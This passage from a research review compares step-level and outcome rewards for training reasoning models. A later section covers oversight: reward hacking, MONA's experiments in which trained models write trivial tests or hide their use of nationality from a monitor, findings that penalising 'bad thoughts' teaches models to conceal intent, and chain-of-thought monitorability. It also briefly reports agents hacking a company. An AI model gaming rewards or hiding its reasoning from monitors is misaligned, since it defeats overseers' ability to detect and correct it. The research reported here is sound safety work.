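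Each figure comes from one training run, and the result for the 10% mixture suggests that runs may vary a lot. That student scored 4.5 points below the outcome-only student, but adding a little step information should not make a student worse if the information helps. The researchers suspect that the two rewards conflicted. Chance could also explain the drop, and it might account for some of the 10-point gain.

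### How much a strong judge achieves without scoring steps

If a teacher's step scores improve a student, the teacher's knowledge may be doing the work. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide some evidence on this, because their judge gives one reward for the student's whole reasoning. It reads the solution and has to reply "Yes" or "No" on whether the solution is correct. The reward depends on the probabilities of the two replies:

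r = σ((log p(Yes) − log p(No)) / τ),

where σ is the logistic function and τ is a temperature. Rewards below a threshold become 0. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and τ is 1, the reward is 0.8. The judge doesn't see the correct answer and produces only one token, so a reward costs very little.

For maths word problems, the judge was Qwen3-8B and the smallest student was Galactica-125M, which wrote its reasoning as short programs. Shen and colleagues report gains of 5 to 10 points for their smallest students, but these come partly from extra questions:

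| Reward for Galactica-125M | Training questions | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 7,356 with known answers | 30.5% |
| Judge | 385,500 without known answers | 33.1% |
| Check against GPT-4's answers | The same 385,500 | 36.0% |
| Judge and a separately trained reward model | The same 385,500 | 40.7% |
| Answer check, judge and reward model | Both sets | 40.1% |

Training with the judge beat training with the answer check by 2.6 points, but it used about 50 times as many questions. On the same extra questions, using GPT-4's answers as the answer key worked better than the judge, and only combining the judge with another reward model did better than that. The other small student, with 350 million parameters, gained about 10 points, but its training included GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions, so the gain is weaker evidence of better general reasoning.

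The benefit was much smaller for a student closer in size to its judge. A 6.7-billion-parameter student rose from 69.1% to 70.4% when training used the judge's rewards on extra questions in addition to the answer check. With a majority vote over 100 answers, the difference shrank to 0.3 points. This fits the idea that a student gains most from a much more knowledgeable judge, although the larger student also had less room to improve.

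Shen and colleagues made a fairer comparison on contest problems. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on the same 919 problems with either an answer check or a judge, Qwen3.5-9B. Average accuracy on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME contests was 12.4% before training, 12.3% with the answer check and 13.9% with the judge. Training with the judge produced this modest gain without step scores or an answer key. A study that compares a teacher's step scores only with an answer check could therefore find a benefit even if scoring individual steps didn't help.

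Judging whole answers doesn't prevent reward hacking either. In some runs without an answer check, the judge's rewards stayed high while the student's accuracy collapsed. Adding an answer check on part of the data made training stable again. So DeepSeek's third objection applies to learned rewards in general, not only to PRMs.

### Imitating the teacher instead

A teacher model that can score answers can usually write them too. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared how much a student model gains from the teacher's feedback and from its answers. It tested general instructions rather than reasoning problems, and the feedback was a preference between whole answers.

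A common method at the time was to fine-tune a student on answers from GPT-3.5 and then train it further on GPT-4's preferences. This second step often improved the student's win rate by more than 10 points. But when Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned students directly on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, the results were as good or better across several families of open models. Once a student had been fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers, training on GPT-4's preferences added very little. Using Claude as both teacher and judge gave similar results.

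The apparent benefit of feedback came largely from replacing a weak teacher with a strong one. This was true even though the model that gave the preferences also evaluated the students, which should have favoured those trained on its preferences. Sharma and colleagues note that feedback can still help when the base model is strong and the judge is more capable than the model whose answers the student imitated.

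The ARES results fit this account, since the teacher's corrected text contributed about twice as much as its scores. Imitation is not always enough for reasoning, though, and a student can also gain from practising on its own attempts. On the deduction tasks of Liu and colleagues, the 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 66.5% on prices and 48.7% on logic by imitating worked solutions. It reached 99.3% and 86.0% when reinforcement learning used the same kind of solutions alongside the student's own attempts.

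*Precise RLAIF* (Peña, 2025), a student project at Stanford, tried to turn imitation and preference into sentence-level feedback. It had a model worsen one sentence in a good answer, then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to prefer the original. According to an AI judge, the trained model's win rate over the untrained model rose from 68.5% to 75.2%. People made only 25 comparisons, the tasks were general instructions, and the trained model had extra training data, so the result at most suggests that the idea deserves a larger test.

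### What theory predicts

A student seems likely to need far more data to learn from final answers than from individual steps. If a solution has 30 steps with two options at each, there are only 60 options to evaluate, but they combine into about a billion complete solutions. The student would need hundreds of millions of examples if it had to see most of them.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, reinforcement learning from outcome rewards needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards as the number of steps grows. The extra factor may be the square or cube of the number of steps, for example, but it is not exponential. The paper concludes that any gap between the two methods in experiments probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in outcome rewards.

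A polynomial factor can be very large in practice. If the factor were the square of the number of steps, a chain of 900 sentences could require 810,000 times as much data. The theorem rules out an exponential gap, but step rewards could still save a lot of time and money.

The assumption that the training data covers the situations a good solution passes through also matters. If a problem has ten steps and the student has an even chance of getting each one right, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts. A GRPO group of 16 rollouts then has a 98% chance of containing no success, in which case the student learns nothing from it. The data would also rarely include the last steps of a correct solution. With reliable step rewards, the student could learn the first step straight away, then reach the second more often, and so on. Step rewards have their clearest theoretical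 advantage on such problems, but Liu and colleagues report failures on very hard problems, so the advantage is not guaranteed.

A second theorem in the paper shows that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward model if a program can check final answers or a model can continue a solution from any point. VinePPO and *Rewarding Progress* obtain step credit in roughly this way, without a teacher rating each sentence. However, a reward that is optimal in theory may still be slow to learn from, and Setlur and colleagues found that the choice of policy made a large difference in practice.

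### The comparisons side by side

VinePPO comes closest to a fair test of whether finer-grained credit improves reasoning, but it estimates that credit from sampled continuations, not a teacher's scores. CAPO is the nearest equivalent that uses such scores, although its two judges provide unequal information.

| Study | What stayed the same | Student | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) | Problems and starting model, but not the amount of labelled data | 70B | PRM or ORM in training | About equal |
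| Lightman and colleagues (2023) | Teacher and solutions | None trained; small reward models | Step labels or whole-solution labels | Step labels better for selection |
| Toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues (2023) | Detector and total reward | Under 1B | Sentence rewards or one reward | Toxicity 0.081 or 0.130 |
| Math-Shepherd (2023) | Base model of the reward models | 7B | Step scores or outcome scores | Steps better by 0.8 to 2.4 points |
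| VinePPO (2024) | PPO settings and answer check | 1.1B and 7B | Sampled step credit or a value network | Step credit more accurate and faster |
| Sharma and colleagues (2024) | Prompts and strong model | Several open models | Strong model's answers or its preferences | Answers as good or better |
| Qiu and colleagues (2025) | Reward model | 3B and 8B | Sentence rewards or a combined score | No gain for 3B, 8 points for 8B, on general instructions |
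| CAPO (2025) | Apparently the judge | 3B and 7B | Marked wrong steps or a whole-answer verdict | Marked steps better by 2.5 and 3.7 points |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Not reported | 0.6B to 3B | Many kinds of step reward | No useful signal |
| *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) | Problems and training settings | 0.5B | Share of correct steps or final answer, one reward each | 63.7% or 53.8% correct |
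| Shen and colleagues (2026) | Contest problems | 0.6B | Judge's whole-answer reward or answer check | Judge better by 1.6 points |

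## What grading the reasoning does to oversight

Some researchers want to reward reasoning steps for the sake of safety, whether or not it improves accuracy. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun make this argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), a post for Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. A system trained on outcomes gets better at whatever raises the measured outcome, and for a very capable system the easiest way to do that may be to tamper with the sensors or corrupt the institutions that do the measuring. If an overseer instead rewards each step for being sensible, the system gets no reward for gaming the final measurement.

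People already trust a lot of work because they understand the process behind it. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought adds that feedback on the process is available even when outcomes aren't, as with forecasts decades ahead.

Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems that end-to-end training later overtook. One commenter on the post doubts that developers would resist the same pressure.

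### Approving a step without rewarding its results

Giving each step its own reward is not enough to get this protection, because most algorithms also credit a step with the rewards that come after it. A student can then learn early steps whose only merit is making later rewards easy to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) remove that credit in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

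Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + E[sum of all later rewards],

while MONA maximises only

r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a).

Here r_now is the immediate reward, and r_approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This amounts to using a discount factor of 0 and relying on the overseer for foresight. The student can still learn long plans, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer beforehand.

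Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which first wrote tests for a short program and then wrote the program. The tests earned a reward for being valid and correct, and the program earned one for passing them. Nothing in the reward required the tests to be thorough. Suppose that thorough and easy tests both earn 0.9, and that the program passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the easy ones:

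| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit to tests, ordinary training | Credit to tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

In the experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. That model earned more measured reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, so the difference came from how far ahead the algorithm optimized. However, the set-up was artificial, because the task had only two steps and the researchers prompted the model to program badly at the start so that training had something to improve.

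ARES uses a discount factor of 1, so each sentence gets credit for all the scores that follow, as in ordinary training. The step version of ExpRL is closer to MONA because a segment's advantage is the change in the judge's score across that segment alone.

The source of the approval matters too. In a second task, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor hardly ever objected. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

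When the researchers then based the approval on outcomes, by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring the summary by the result, the hidden use of nationality came back. Math-Shepherd and VinePPO also score a step by what happens after it, so their scores would not give MONA's protection. A teacher can provide suitable approval by reading a sentence and predicting whether it will help, as long as it doesn't look at how the attempt turns out.

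This protection also limits the student to learning plans that the overseer can follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Similarly, a substitution that simplifies an equation ten lines later earns no reward unless the teacher sees its purpose.

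Developers can give up some of the protection to improve performance by letting the algorithm count rewards a few steps ahead. In a simple grid world, a longer horizon made cheating more likely, but the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task when the overseer was noisier. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected test results. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

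### The chain of thought as evidence

A monitor can read a model's chain of thought to look for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that this opportunity is valuable but fragile. Its roughly 40 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two also worked on MONA.

Their argument starts from training that rewards only the final answer. Because the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads, a model may write down a plan to cheat that it would keep out of its answer. On hard problems it may have to write the plan down, because a transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading language models, can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to write something down and read it back.

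When a teacher model scores each sentence, the student can increase its reward either by reasoning better or by writing more acceptable sentences without changing how it reaches the answer. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI found that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent.

Grading arithmetic is a milder intervention. In the pencil problem, the student gains nothing by hiding the subtraction, and the simplest way to raise its score is to subtract correctly. But scores for correctness can still change what a student writes. Under the ARES prompt, a wrong guess that the student later abandons gets a low score, even if trying it led to the right method. The student could learn to leave out false starts and doubts, which are useful to someone who wants to know how it reached its answer. The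 ARES and CAPO results measure accuracy and the quality of the text, so they don't show how large this effect is.

Korbak and colleagues say that rewarding valid steps might make reasoning less faithful, as might rewarding brevity, style or inoffensive content. They also say that nobody yet understands well how much of this pressure is tolerable.

Reasoning can become less informative even when it isn't graded. Long training on outcomes alone may let the text drift away from readable English, and a teacher model could counteract this by scoring unclear sentences lower. A reward for the final output also puts some pressure on the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both.

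Korbak and colleagues think process supervision could plausibly improve alignment by making models reason in safer ways, and that a large improvement might justify a small loss of monitorability. To make that trade, a developer would have to measure both the improvement and the loss.

### What developers do

OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought directly when training reasoning models. In 2026, it reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally broken this policy. A new automated check had found graded reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept the policy. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly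 agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

OpenAI repeated the rule in guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026, two months after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Scoring a reasoning model's private chain of thought sentence by sentence, as ARES does with its rationales, would break this rule.

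Anthropic has had similar accidents. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research argues that such accidents give a misleading picture of how well aligned the models are. For example, researchers might mistake bad behaviour for an honest error because the reasoning looked innocent. Later models could also learn to reason this way if developers begin training them on text from the affected models. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitorability, so preserving it was not a top priority.

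Settling these disputes requires measuring monitorability, which OpenAI defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. OpenAI's tests suggested that reinforcement learning, at the scale used at the time, did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. It has published many of these tests so that other developers can report results too. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that needs fewer resources, in which a general-purpose model rates the reasoning for legibility (how easy it is to follow) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains).

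More recently, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than earlier models, the Financial Express reported in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, but the article doesn't link the decline to graded reasoning. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

### Private reasoning and written explanations

The objection is much weaker for text that a model writes for a reader. Korbak and colleagues point out that when someone prompts an ordinary model to think aloud, the text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. A monitor could never treat it as a candid record, so grading it sacrifices less oversight. The ARES rationales are this kind of text. A teacher can mark each sentence of a legal argument, or of a worked solution for a pupil, to make the published text correct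 and clear.

A developer could therefore leave the private reasoning ungraded and have a teacher score only the explanation that follows, so that the pressure on the reasoning is indirect. But this gives up much of the intended benefit of sentence scores, because in a modern reasoning model the 900 sentences that share one reward are mostly private, and the explanation may be short. The credit assignment problem is therefore worst in the private reasoning, where scoring also does the most harm to monitoring.

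### When there is no stronger teacher

Sentence scores from a stronger model also can't be used to train the strongest model, since nobody has a stronger one to score it. A reference solution can partly compensate when the judge is no stronger than the student, as in ExpRL. This works only for problems someone has already solved, and the judge may still wrongly score a correct solution that takes an unfamiliar approach.

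A model can also criticise its own work without a reference, but its criticism tends to be lenient. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked their model to write a proof and assess it in the same response. The model tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

Their solution was to train the verifier first. Mathematical experts gave proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The verifier read each proof without a reference solution, listed any problems and predicted the score. Its reward was

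1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

This let the verifier earn full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, again on experts' judgements, to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement, so some of that rise may reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than identifying flaws more accurately.

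The verifier then became the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own proof, and its reward, apart from a check on the format, was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its predicted score × quality of its assessment.

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0.5. If the model's self-assessment gives that score and describes the flaw properly, the reward is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the self-assessment gives a perfect score, the reward is at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. The model therefore gets a higher reward for assessing the proof honestly than for overstating its score, and it gets the highest reward, 1, for fixing the flaw before finishing.

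As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each proof many times. If one reading has a 10% chance of catching a subtle error, 64 independent readings have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once. Real readings by one model are not fully independent. More readings also produce more false alarms, so the meta-verifier checked each reported problem, since confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, labels made this way completely replaced the experts' labels.

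The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts checked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The results took a great deal of computation, with 64 candidate proofs for each problem, 64 analyses of each candidate and up to 16 rounds of revision.

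This is good evidence that a developer can get a useful teacher without having a stronger model, at least in mathematics, where experts largely agree on what counts as a valid proof. Experts still had to start the process, and it would not catch a mistake that the verifier and meta-verifier both consistently overlook. The verifier gave each finished proof one score and never graded the private reasoning behind it. That avoids direct pressure on the chain of thought, but it doesn't show whether a teacher built this way could score single sentences well enough to train on.
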